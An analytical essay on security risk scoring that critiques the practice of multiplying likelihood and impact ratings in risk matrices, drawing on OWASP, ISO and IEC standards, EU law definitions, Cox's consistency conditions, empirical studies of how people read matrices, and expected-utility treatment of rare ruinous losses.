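If low, medium and high count as 0, 1 and 2, the severity in OWASP's grid depends only on the sum of likelihood and impact, from Note at 0 to Critical at 4. Adding can replace multiplying, as it did with the indices of FIPS 65, but only when each step multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed factor, and OWASP doesn't define its levels that way.

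Because OWASP averages its impact scores, a flaw that could bankrupt a company can be rated as having only medium business impact. For example, a flaw might score 9 for financial damage (bankruptcy), 1 for damage to reputation (minimal), 2 for non-compliance (a minor breach) and 3 for privacy (one person's data exposed). The average is 3.75, which is medium. OWASP allows a company to give some factors more weight than others, and a company that could go bankrupt has good reason to give financial damage more weight. OWASP also suggests adjusting the scores until the ratings agree with those of a team of experts. This makes the ratings more consistent, but the method then can't be used to correct the experts' mistakes.

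OWASP returns to money when it discusses whether a flaw is worth fixing. In its example, spending $100,000 to prevent $2,000 of fraud a year would take 50 years to pay off, although damage to the company's reputation might cost much more. But its general rule is to fix the most severe risks first, on the grounds that fixing lesser ones does not improve the overall risk profile, even when the fix is cheap. That rule is hard to reconcile with the example. A $1,000 repair that removes $50,000 of expected loss is worth making whatever the flaw's severity rating.

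OWASP also multiplied an estimate of likelihood by an average technical impact to rank the entries in its 2013 list of the ten most serious web application risks. OWASP's *Top 10 2013 Note About Risks* (2013) warned that the result did not account for how likely an attacker was to appear or for the effect on any particular business. The Risk Rating Methodology is still online, but it now opens with a notice about a long dispute over how to weight attackers' skill, and points readers to more established methods, listing SP 800-30 first.

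### The international standards

ISO/IEC 27005:2022 is guidance for organisations that follow ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Its general definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", does not mention likelihood or impact, but the guidance treats combining likelihood and consequences as the common way to assess the level of a risk. Organisations may use words, numbers or both. An annex provides sample scales and a five-by-five matrix as illustrations. An organisation can follow the standard with a matrix, a calculation in dollars, or another method that it can apply consistently.

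IEC 62443-3-2, published in 2020, applies to industrial control systems, such as those that run factories and power stations. An organisation using the standard divides its system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between them. For each threat to a zone, it estimates the impact and likelihood before counting the effect of security measures, much as FIPS 65 required analysts to ignore existing safeguards at first. It combines the two estimates and compares the result with the risk it has decided to tolerate. If the risk is too high, it adds security measures and assesses the remaining risk.

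The sample matrices are again in an annex and differ in size, so two plants can both follow the standard and give the same threat different levels. An earlier draft also did arithmetic on the ratings, a step the engineer Jens Braband criticised.

### Definitions in laws and in AI guidance

Several recent EU laws contain their own definitions of risk. *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, imposes security duties on organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces the NIS2 definition and lists the same wording for the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, adopted on the same day as NIS2. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers products with digital components, defines "cybersecurity risk" in nearly identical words. The AI Act, also from 2024, has a shorter definition that covers harm in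 general.

In the United States, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 in 2023 as voluntary guidance. NIST (2026) released a draft of its successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on 9 December 2026. (SI stands for "super intelligence".)

| Document | Wording | Scales | How likelihood and impact combine | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-30, by Stoneburner and colleagues | "multiplying the ratings assigned for threat likelihood" and impact | Three levels each; four or five optional | Product, then a label | Withdrawn in 2012 |
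| SP 800-30 Revision 1, by NIST | "typically a function of" impact and likelihood | Five levels each, as samples | Sample lookup tables; other methods allowed | Current |
| OWASP Risk Rating Methodology | "Risk = Likelihood * Impact" | Factors from 0 to 9, then three levels | Averages, then a grid | Online, with a notice pointing to other methods |
| ISO/IEC 27005:2022 | "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | The organisation's choice; samples in an annex | The organisation's choice | Published in 2022 |
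| IEC 62443-3-2 | Risk as a combination of impact and likelihood | The organisation's choice; samples in an annex | Usually a matrix | Published in 2020 |
| NIS2, by the European Union | "a combination of the magnitude of such loss or disruption" and the incident's likelihood | None in the definition | Open | In force |
| Cyber Resilience Act | As in NIS2 | None in the definition | Open | In force since 2024; most duties apply from December 2027 |
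| AI Act | A combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm" | None in the definition | Open | In force since 2024, applying in stages |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | A "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences | None in the definition | Open | Draft successor out for comment |

None of the four definitions at the foot of the table specifies how to combine likelihood and impact. A company could multiply them, use a lookup table, or rank events by impact and use likelihood only to break ties. Ranking by impact would put the destructive attack above phishing even if the attack's chance fell from one in 50 to one in 500, but ranking by expected loss would then put phishing first. The company could defend either ranking under the same legal definition.

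A law's other provisions may limit how a company can combine likelihood and impact. NIS2 requires security measures to be proportionate, and any assessment of proportionality must consider both the likelihood and the severity of incidents. A company that ignored either would have trouble defending its decisions, but NIS2 does not require it to multiply the two. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a "significant" cybersecurity risk as one with a high likelihood of an incident that could have a severe negative impact. This definition sets a threshold for each factor, so a very large impact cannot make up for a low likelihood as it can when the two are multiplied.

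People often interpret looser definitions of risk as multiplication. *An Enhanced Risk Formula for Software Security Vulnerabilities*, a 2014 article for practitioners, defines risk as the combination of an event's probability and its consequence, then states in the next sentence that this generally means "Risk = Likelihood × Impact". The article distinguishes risk from criticality, which it defines as probability times severity, though the two products appear to be the same.

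## What multiplying ratings does to the ranking of risks

A security team that takes "Risk = Likelihood × Impact" as an instruction usually applies it to ratings from 1 to 5, which gives this grid of scores:

| | Likelihood 1 | Likelihood 2 | Likelihood 3 | Likelihood 4 | Likelihood 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Impact 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Impact 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
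| Impact 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Impact 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The scores run from 1 to 25, but the 25 cells contain only 14 different numbers. No pair of ratings gives 7, 11, or anything between 20 and 25. Fifteen of the cells score below 10.

The company from the earlier examples might rate phishing 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, and the destructive attack 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Both risks would then score 5, although the expected loss from the attack is twice as large. They would still tie if the attack cost $1 billion instead of $10 million, because impact ratings stop at 5. An event rated 3 for both likelihood and impact would score 9 and rank above both.

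### Rankings that depend on the labels

Suppose the company also loses laptops, and rates that risk 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact. Lost laptops score 3 × 2 = 6 and the destructive attack scores 1 × 5 = 5, so the laptops rank first. The numbers 1 to 5 are only one way to label five levels. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists several others in use, including 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With those labels, the laptops score 4 × 2 = 8 and the attack scores 1 × 16 = 16, so the attack ranks first even though both risks are still rated at the same levels.

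Numbering the levels in the opposite direction can also reverse a ranking. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises a 2013 study by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, who examined 30 papers on risk matrices in the oil and gas industry. Five of the papers used scales on which 1 was the worst level, so the lowest score was the most urgent. On the usual scale, the destructive attack scores 5 and an event rated 3 for both factors scores 9, so the attack comes second. If the team reverses the numbering, the attack becomes 5 × 1 and the other event stays 3 × 3, so the scores are the same but the attack comes first.

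Nothing in the ratings requires the team to multiply them, either. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) found no guidance on how to combine the two ratings, though most users multiplied them. One of Wall's examples is a US Army matrix with five levels of likelihood and four of impact. Wall describes its scores as weighted products, but its cells contain weighted sums, 0.4 times the likelihood rating plus 0.6 times the impact rating. An event that is almost never expected but catastrophic scores 2.8, and one that is almost certain but negligible scores 2.6. Multiplying the same ratings gives 4 and 5, which ranks the negligible event first.

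All of these results occur because ratings record only order. If a conclusion changes when a team relabels the levels with different numbers in the same order, the ratings don't support it.

People who design scoring methods still multiply ratings, sometimes knowing the method's limits. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a protocol published in December 2025 for governing AI in virtual-reality psychotherapy, includes a matrix that multiplies likelihood by impact. The protocol acknowledges that this assumes evenly spaced ratings, which nobody has demonstrated, and calls the tool a prototype.

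*MCP-in-SoS* (2026) multiplies five factors to score weaknesses in MCP servers, which are programs that connect AI models to outside tools and data. It uses two public catalogues of software weaknesses and attack patterns. Likelihood is the product of how likely the attack is, how likely attackers are to exploit the weakness, and a factor that grows with the number of ways programmers can introduce the weakness. Impact is the typical severity times a factor that grows with the number of kinds of harm listed. The score therefore depends partly on how fully the catalogues' editors described each weakness. The first two likelihood factors also sound very similar, so the formula may count the same evidence twice.

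### Why rare but severe events rank too low

Relabelling shows that the ranking is arbitrary, but not which risks lose by it. That depends on how the levels relate to real quantities. Likelihoods and losses in security range over many orders of magnitude, so teams often define levels that each cover a range several times larger than the one below. The tenfold steps of FIPS 65 are a clear example. Its analysts added the index numbers, and the table shows what happens if a team multiplies them instead:

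| Event | Impact index | Frequency index | Annual loss expectancy | Product of the indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million once in 300 years | 8 | 1 | $333,000 | 8 |
| $100,000 once in 100 days | 5 | 4 | $333,000 | 20 |
| $10,000 once in 100 days | 4 | 4 | $33,000 | 16 |
| $1,000 once in 3 years | 3 | 3 | $333 | 9 |

The $10,000 event has twice the score of the $100 million event but only a tenth of its expected loss. Even the $1,000 event outranks the $100 million event, although its expected loss is a thousand times smaller.

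The reason is a fact about products. For any two numbers a and b,

a × b = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²] / 4

When each step on the likelihood and impact scales multiplies the real quantity by the same factor, the expected loss depends only on the sum of the likelihood rating a and the impact rating b. For a given sum, the product of the ratings falls as the gap between them grows. Among risks with the same expected loss, those with the most unequal ratings, such as rare but severe events, therefore get the lowest scores.

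Frequent, small losses have the same problem. A $10 loss that occurs a hundred times a day has indices of 1 and 8, so it also scores 8. But the company is likely to notice this loss whatever its score, because it shows up in the accounts every month, while an event that happens once in 300 years leaves no such regular reminder.

The error is smaller on a five-level scale. If each step is still a factor of ten, the product reverses the order of two cells only when it ranks 2 × 3 above the more severe event, 1 × 5, which has ten times the expected loss. It also gives the same score to 1 × 4 and 2 × 2, whose expected losses differ by a factor of ten. The cells 1 × 5, 2 × 4 and 3 × 3 represent the same expected loss but score 5, 8 and 9.

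Multiplying ratings would be roughly right if the levels divided the actual ranges of likelihood and loss into equal parts. A rating of 3 out of 5 would then mean up to 60% of the maximum, and the product of two ratings would be proportional to the largest expected loss those ratings allow. However, a company whose worst loss is $10 million would have impact levels $2 million wide, so events costing $5,000 and $1.9 million would both get an impact rating of 1.

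### Very different risks with the same rating

Any scale with only a few levels gives some unequal risks the same rating, an effect known as range compression. If each level of likelihood and impact spans a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can differ by almost a factor of ten on each scale, so one can have almost a hundred times the expected loss of the other.

The highest level is often worse because it has no upper limit. JPT's summary gives an example in which every loss above $20 million counts as catastrophic. A $50 billion loss, roughly what the oil company BP lost in the Macondo well blowout, would get the same rating as a loss just above $20 million. A better estimate of the larger loss would not change its rating, since it is already at the top of the scale.

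Open-ended levels can also reverse a ranking. Krisper repeats a case from earlier work on a US military safety standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably count as "frequent", the highest level, so the rating depends on the size of each leak. The ten-pound leak is rated higher, even though the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

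In another of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every half year. On the scales given, impact times frequency is 2 × 3 = 6 for the car and 4 × 1 = 4 for the plane, so the car ranks higher even though the plane leaks more oil, 200 litres a year. Krisper puts the car's yearly total at about 100 litres, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the reversal is much worse than Krisper describes.

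Of the 24 problems that Krisper lists, the most useful for a practising team concern the boundaries between levels. If an estimate falls from just above the boundary between 1 and 2 to just below it, the rating drops from 2 to 1 and the risk score halves, although the estimate has hardly changed. A team that is unsure which of three levels an event belongs to must still record one, and later readers of the score can't tell that the team was unsure. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel tested a related weakness by varying the width of the levels, and found that a small change in the boundaries could greatly change the ranking.

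Krisper, who was developing a quantitative method for the same purpose, concludes that teams should avoid risk matrices altogether. Not all of the 24 problems support that conclusion, as Krisper partly concedes. A team that calculates in dollars can also leave out an important factor, and may wait years to find out whether its estimate was accurate.

### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Many teams decide what to do about a risk from the colour of its cell, usually green, yellow or red, instead of ranking risks by the product. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, is the best-known analysis of whether such colours can agree with expected loss. It sets out three conditions that a sensible matrix should meet. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains them step by step.

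Both likelihood and impact run from 0 to 1, and the true size of a risk is their product. The conditions are:

- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness.** If likelihood and impact both rise gradually, the colour cannot jump from green to red without passing through yellow.
- **Consistent colouring.** Risks of equal size should have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox required it only for red and green and let yellow take the cells that overlap with both.

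These requirements determine most of the colours, even though they seem undemanding. For example, a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Suppose two cells meet at a likelihood of 0.6, and both cover impacts from 0.8 to 1. An event in the lower cell with likelihood 0.59 and impact 0.99 has a risk of 0.58. An event in the upper cell with likelihood 0.61 and impact 0.81 has a risk of 0.49. If the lower cell were green and the upper one red, the event in the green cell would have the higher risk.

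The lowest row and column also can't contain a red cell. The lowest likelihood level starts at 0, so it includes events so improbable that their expected loss is almost nothing, however bad they are. Some of these would be smaller risks than events in the green corner, where both factors are low. Cox added the other two conditions and proved that the whole lowest row and column must be green, and that nothing in the second row or column can be red.

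Cox's conditions allow only one pattern for a three-by-three matrix with three colours. The cell for highest likelihood and highest impact is red, the lowest row and column are green, and the other three cells are yellow. NIST's withdrawn 2002 guide has this pattern, and it rates every unlikely event as Low. A matrix can therefore have the colours Cox's conditions require and still be a poor guide to rare disasters.

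The conditions also permit only one pattern for a four-by-four matrix and two for a five-by-five. Krisper prints one of the five-by-five patterns, in which 17 of the 25 cells are low, five are medium and three are high. Its second row is entirely low, so an event with a 39% chance of causing the maximum loss is rated a low risk. A company that found this unacceptable would have to give up one of the conditions or change the scale.

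The result depends on dividing each axis into equal parts starting from zero. If each level instead covers a range ten times larger than the one below, risks of similar size lie along the grid's diagonals, and a severe but fairly rare event can be rated red without breaking weak consistency. The lowest level then needs a lower limit, because a level defined as "less than once in ten years" also includes events expected once in a million years.

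Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. The consistent three-by-three matrix shows why. If likelihood and impact are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, a manager who sees only colours can be certain of the order only when one risk is red and the other green, which is true of 12% of pairs. Another 43% have the same colour. In the remaining 44%, one risk is yellow and the other is red or green, so the colours probably give the right order but might not.

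The figure includes only the pairs that the colours are certain to rank correctly. The colours also rank many other pairs correctly, so the figure does not mean that matrices get nine pairs out of ten wrong.

### When the ranking is worse than chance

Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than a coin toss when the more likely events tend to be the less harmful ones. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes the two-by-two matrix used to show this. An event is high risk if likelihood and impact are both high, low risk if both are low, and medium risk otherwise.

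To see it in money, let the boundary between low and high be a probability of 50% in the year and an impact of $5 million. Suppose also that all the company's risks lie on a line, so that the probability plus the impact as a share of $10 million always comes to 0.75. Three of them might be:

| Probability in the year | Impact | Level of risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $1 million | Medium | $650,000 |
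| 37.5% | $3.75 million | Low | $1.41 million |
| 5% | $7 million | Medium | $350,000 |

Of the three examples, the low risk has the largest expected loss. The pattern holds along the whole line, where every low risk has an expected loss above $1.25 million and every medium risk has one below that. If impacts are spread evenly along the line, two thirds of the risks are medium, and a team that compared random pairs by level, tossing a coin when the levels were equal, would get the order right 28% of the time, compared with 50% if it ignored the matrix and always tossed a coin.

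Here the errors rank lopsided risks too high, whereas multiplying the FIPS 65 indices ranked them too low, because the scales differ. When levels are equal slices, expected loss falls as two factors with a given sum become more unequal, but the matrix treats one high rating as worse than two low ones. When each level is ten times the last, expected loss depends only on the sum of the ratings, but multiplying them gives unequal ratings a lower score. A team that does not know how its levels are spaced cannot tell whether it is ranking lopsided risks too high or too low.

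The example needs a coarse matrix and risks that fall almost perfectly on a line. Real risks don't line up so neatly, but the same tendency may be widespread. Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018) quotes Cox's view that "negative correlation may be common in practice", because organisations face a mix of frequent small events and rare large ones. Phishing and the destructive attack are such a mix. Vatanpour and colleagues add that safety work tends to produce this pattern, because people try hardest to prevent the most serious events and so make them rarer.

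The researchers tested the idea on 12 blood-borne infections that Canadian patients could catch from transfusions, using figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated, at −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking. The matrix still separated the medium risks from the low ones correctly. Range compression was severe, since risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 were all rated low. The researchers found a misranking only after they generated four artificial infections from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium although their calculated risk was smaller than that of a virus rated low.

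This result is somewhat reassuring, but the test favoured the matrix. The researchers used levels that grew tenfold, which suited data spanning six orders of magnitude. They also assigned the severities themselves, giving each of five categories a power of ten, so the "true" risks depended partly on the same judgments as the matrix. They advised people to keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to decide by the matrix alone.

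### Arithmetic that sets security requirements

People can correct a misleading rank in discussion if they notice it, but this is harder when a formula turns the score into a requirement. In *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, Braband (2016) criticised such a formula in the August 2015 draft of IEC 62443-3-2, the standard for industrial control systems.

The draft's sample matrix multiplied likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, as in the grid above. The draft set the tolerable score at 4, without giving a reason, and divided every score by 4. It then subtracted 0.25 from the result, rounded down to a whole number and capped the answer at 4 to get the target security level for that part of the plant. The standard's other parts define these levels by the attacker that a system should withstand. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, and level 4 against skilled, highly motivated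 attackers with extensive resources.

The formula gives these targets for the 14 possible scores:

| Score | Target security level |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 1 |
| 9, 10, 12 | 2 |
| 15, 16 | 3 |
| 20, 25 | 4 |

A deliberate attack that would wreck the plant, but that the assessor considers remote, scores 1 × 5 = 5. This sets the target at level 1, which is meant for accidents and casual misuse. If the draft had numbered its ratings 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and kept the rest of the formula, the same attack would score 16 and require level 3.

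Braband asked what the formula would mean if the levels had letters instead of numbers. Nobody could say what B × C or B × C divided by 4 means, or why the letters should be multiplied instead of added. Giving each level a typical numerical value would not be enough to fix the method. In an example from a related technique for analysing equipment failures, Braband found scenarios with equal scores whose real risks differed by a factor of almost 1,000.

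The formula also produces only one number, whereas the standard sets a separate security level for each of seven kinds of requirement, such as user authentication, data integrity and confidentiality. Applying that number to all seven would often lead to excessive requirements, such as strong encryption in a system whose data are not secret.

The draft presented its matrix and formula as examples, but Braband thought its description of the process made clear that companies were meant to copy them, and called the approach dangerous because users would no longer need to think about security in qualitative terms. Braband's proposal keeps the matrix but drops the arithmetic. A team places each attack scenario in a coloured cell of the matrix, decides which kinds of protection are too weak, raises their level and checks every scenario again.

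### How people read and combine ratings

These criticisms concern what follows from the numbers. Few experiments have tested whether people reason in the same way. In *An empirical test of the perceived relationship between risk and the constituents*, Sommestad, Karlzén and colleagues (2016) asked ten people to assess 105 possible security incidents, rating the risk of each separately from its probability and severity, to see how the three ratings were related.

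In a study by Sommestad and colleagues, a model that added probability and severity explained 54.0% or 38.4% of the variation in participants' risk ratings, depending on how risk was measured. Including the product of the two raised these figures by only 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points, and the gain was not statistically significant for most participants. The researchers concluded that people do not see risk as a product, whatever their expertise, and that a procedure such as a risk matrix could therefore help them.

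The small gain is weaker evidence that people were adding than it looks. If ratings are independent and evenly spread from 1 to 5, their sum already accounts for 90% of the variation in their product. Someone who multiplied perfectly would therefore show a gain of only ten percentage points, and someone whose ratings were partly random would show a smaller one. Under the same assumption, if the sum explained 54% of the variation for such a person, the gain would be about six points, so the observed 1.5 still suggests that people were mostly adding. But the sample was only ten people, and adding was not necessarily a mistake. If they thought of each step on the scale as several times worse than the last, adding was the right way to combine the ratings, and a matrix of products would have made their rankings less accurate.

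Larger experiments have tested how people read a matrix that someone else has filled in. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised University of Cambridge studies with a total of 2,699 members of the British public. Participants answered questions about one or two flood risks. In the harder questions, they compared risks on a scale where each level was five times the previous one.

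In the first study, people who saw a standard matrix answered an average of 7.60 of these 18 questions correctly, compared with 7.21 for people who read a short paragraph of text. The difference was not statistically significant. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right did slightly better than those who read the text, averaging 7.75.

The second study changed the labels for some participants, who saw levels numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the last. The average score was 7.61 with the ordinary labels and 10.39 with the new ones. The new labels made it easy to answer questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, but the improvement remained large when the researchers left those questions out.

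The experiment suggests that numbering levels from 1 to 5 misleads readers about the distance between them, even after someone has explained it. If each level of likelihood and impact is five times the last, the better labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 would also let multiplication rank the cells correctly by expected loss. However, only a minority of the participants had used risk matrices before, and those who had may respond differently to an unfamiliar format.

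The colours in a risk matrix may also distort people's priorities. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Which risk should I fix?* that people prefer to reduce a risk when that moves it into a cell of a different colour. The most numerate participants were the most likely to show this bias. A manager with the same preference might pay for a small improvement that turns a yellow risk green instead of a much larger one that leaves a red risk red. Sutherland and Protopopescu advise leaving colour out of a matrix meant to inform people, though it may be useful for persuading them.

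### The case for keeping matrices

Defenders of matrices accept much of this and deny that it matters. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, agrees with all four of the limitations that Cox lists, but argues that most do harm only when a team relies on a matrix alone. In this view, a matrix gets people talking, keeps a workshop on track and sorts a long list into risks that need attention now and risks that can wait. If a risk is in the top ten, it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. (Talbot has helped to build risk-assessment software in which users can make their own matrices.)

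Talbot is right that discussion has value. A team that argues over whether an attack is a 2 or a 4 may discover that half of its members did not know about a missing backup. But according to Pickering's *Risk matrices*, matrices are also used to rank hazards, justify proposals and demonstrate that a safeguard has worked. These uses all depend on the result being at least roughly correct.

Some errors are also much larger than a swap between third and fourth place. In the five-by-five grid, 15 of the 25 cells score higher than a risk rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. If a company has ten risks in those cells, the rare but severe risk does not reach the top ten.

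Talbot adds the ratings and writes that multiplying them "would also deliver the same functional results". The 25 cells of Talbot's matrix make 300 pairs, and the two methods rank 274 of them the same way. In 22 pairs only one method gives a tie, and in four the order reverses. That is close to what Talbot claims. But in all four reversals, multiplying puts a moderate risk above one with ratings of 1 and 5. In 20 of the 22 pairs with one tie, the sums are equal and multiplying ranks the risk with the more balanced ratings higher. The choice of method makes little difference overall, but it matters most for rare, severe events.

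Better definitions of risks and levels should reduce disagreement about ratings, but agreement does not make it valid to multiply the ratings. Talbot defends matrices by arguing that critics have tested bad ones, and complains that Cox's article has a poor table of consequences and no proper descriptions of likelihood. Talbot also argues that well-defined risks and levels lead independent teams to similar ratings. A vague risk such as "loss of sensitive data" could mean a stolen briefcase or a foreign intelligence operation, and two people who imagine different events will rate them differently. But FIPS 65 defined its levels in dollars and days, and multiplying its indices still puts a $333 risk above a $333,000 one.

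There is little direct evidence that risk matrices improve decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published studies showing that they do and found none. Their search dates from 2013, and finding none doesn't prove that matrices don't help. *A comparative overview of aggregation methods of a graphical risk assessment*, a 2025 study of a critical infrastructure project, reports that most risk surveys still use matrices, despite repeated criticism that they neglect uncertainty and psychology.

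Designers can also keep the grid without multiplying the ratings. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025) describes a five-by-five matrix for rating attacks on space systems. Its scores run from 1 to 25 but are not products of likelihood and impact. This approach lets designers score a rare but catastrophic attack as high as they like, but they have to justify each cell instead of relying on a formula.

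Talbot recommends comparing the costs and benefits of safeguards separately, rather than letting a matrix decide how to spend money. In the article's example, a leaking pipe in a staff kitchen is a low risk, but a plumber costs so little that the company should obviously fix it. If teams followed this advice, they would use the score only to select which risks to estimate properly. The company could then tolerate many scoring errors among the risks it went on to estimate in dollars. Leaving out the destructive attack would be harder to recover from, because a score of 5 out of 25 gives the company a reason not to estimate the attack's cost at all.

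## Rare but severe events: what the product leaves out

Estimating every risk in dollars avoids the errors that come from multiplying ratings. But even with perfect estimates, two risks with the same expected loss can call for different decisions.

Suppose a firm worth $50 million faces two risks. Risk A is petty fraud, which happens ten times a year on average and costs $10,000 each time. Risk B is an attack that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would cost $100 million. If these figures are exactly right, each product is $100,000 a year, so A and B tie when ranked by expected loss.

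### Equal products, unlike risks

The product gives the average yearly loss, and the standard deviation measures how far individual years typically fall from that average. If events happen independently at a steady rate of λ a year, the number per year follows a Poisson distribution, which has a standard deviation of √λ. If each event costs L dollars, the yearly loss has a mean of λL and a standard deviation of L√λ.

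| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events a year | 10 | 0.001 |
| Loss per event | $10,000 | $100 million |
| Expected loss a year | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Standard deviation | About $32,000 | About $3.2 million |
| Most the firm loses in 99 years out of 100 | $180,000 | $0 |
| Chance of losing more than $50 million in a year | Practically zero | 0.1% |

Fraud would exhaust the firm's $50 million only if it happened 5,000 times in one year. Even a year with 30 frauds, costing $300,000, has a one-in-four-million chance of happening. Risk B costs nothing in 999 years out of 1,000. A manager who prepares for the worst year in a hundred would therefore set aside $180,000 for Risk A and nothing for Risk B.

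The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made the same comparison in deaths in its 1975 reactor study. An accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years both average one death a year. The NRC observed that society generally takes a worse view of the single large accident, and cited public attitudes to plane crashes and road deaths. It suggested that people may assume a disaster is likely if it is possible at all. If so, their attitude rests on a mistake about likelihood that better information could correct.

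Some evidence counts against this explanation. *Risk Management and Acceptable Risk Criteria* (Otway and von Winterfeldt, 1982) describes an experiment in which lay people judged nuclear power the riskiest of 30 technologies and activities, yet gave it the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. They apparently meant more by "risk" than average deaths, though some may have taken "an average year" to mean a year without a disaster. In any case, a mistake about likelihood can't explain a preference between A and B, because the firm knows both likelihoods exactly.

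Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the product itself. They called "probability times consequence" a misleading definition and proposed "probability and consequence" instead. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario s therefore comes with a probability p and a consequence x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

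R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

For the firm, the set contains (fraud, 10 a year, $10,000) and (attack, 0.001 a year, $100 million), so the two remain distinct. The consequence can also have several parts, such as deaths and dollars, without any exchange rate between them. An analyst who sorts the scenarios by size can draw a curve of the probability of losing at least a given amount. Kaplan and Garrick held that this curve is the risk; the sum of the products gives only its mean.

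This definition's weakness is that it does not rank risks. A manager with money for one safeguard still has to decide whether A or B is worse, and a set of triplets does not settle that. The product is a rule for deciding, so anyone who rejects it needs another rule and a reason to prefer it.

### Ruin

The simplest reason is that only B, the attack, would put the firm out of business. Over a thousand years each risk costs $100 million on average. The firm can pay for fraud out of revenue, at about $100,000 a year, but it would have to bear the full cost of the attack at once. If the attack comes in the third year, the firm won't be in business for the remaining 997 years over which the average spreads the loss.

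Small chances of ruin also accumulate. If the firm has 20 independent risks like B, management might accept each one because its expected loss is only $100,000 a year. Together they give the firm a 2% chance of ruin each year and an 18% chance within ten years. The expected losses correctly add up to $2 million a year, but 20 risks like A would have the same total and almost no chance of ruining the firm.

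A team can include some of this in the impact figure. If the attack closes the firm, the owners lose the profits of later years and the staff lose their jobs, so the true cost may be well above the $100 million of direct damage. The team is right to count those losses, and doing so raises B's product. But for any revised figure, some steady, affordable stream of small losses has the same average, so the product still gives both risks the same score.

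Another option is to judge the largest losses by their probability alone. The radiation-protection specialists Beninson and Lindell note in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities* that people may refuse a very large new kind of consequence however improbable it is. Every firm has some chance of being destroyed, so no firm could apply that literally, but it could set a ceiling on the yearly chance of ruin, say 1 in 2,000, and compare costs only among plans that stay below it. Risk B would exceed that ceiling and risk A would not. The drawback is that a loss of $49 million, which the firm would barely survive, doesn't count towards the ceiling.

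### Risk aversion and expected utility

Economists have a more gradual way to count large losses. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 1993) traces the idea to Bernoulli's 18th-century answer to the St Petersburg paradox. In the usual version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each outcome adds $1 to the expected prize (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the expected prize is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play.

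Bernoulli's explanation was that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they already have. They should therefore average the usefulness, or utility, of the possible payoffs instead of the dollar amounts. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a player with no other wealth should value the game at $4. Economists call people risk-averse if they prefer a guaranteed sum to a gamble with a larger expected payoff.

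With losses, each further dollar hurts more than the last because fewer remain. To see what B is worth avoiding, find the certain yearly cost c that would be exactly as bad for a firm with wealth w and utility u:

u(w − c) = 0.999 × u(w) + 0.001 × u(w − $100 million)

With logarithmic utility, the answer depends heavily on the size of the firm:

| Firm's wealth | Certain yearly cost as bad as risk B |
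|---|---|
| $101 million | $465,000 |
| $110 million | $263,000 |
| $200 million | $139,000 |
| $1 billion | $105,000 |
| $10 billion | $100,500 |

For risk A, the figure is within $5 of $100,000 in every row. A firm with $110 million could therefore justify paying up to $263,000 a year to eliminate risk B. The National Bureau of Standards' 1974 rule, that a safeguard must cost less than it saves in expected loss, would have limited the firm to $100,000. Strictly applied, the rule would also forbid most insurance, because insurers charge more than they expect to pay out.

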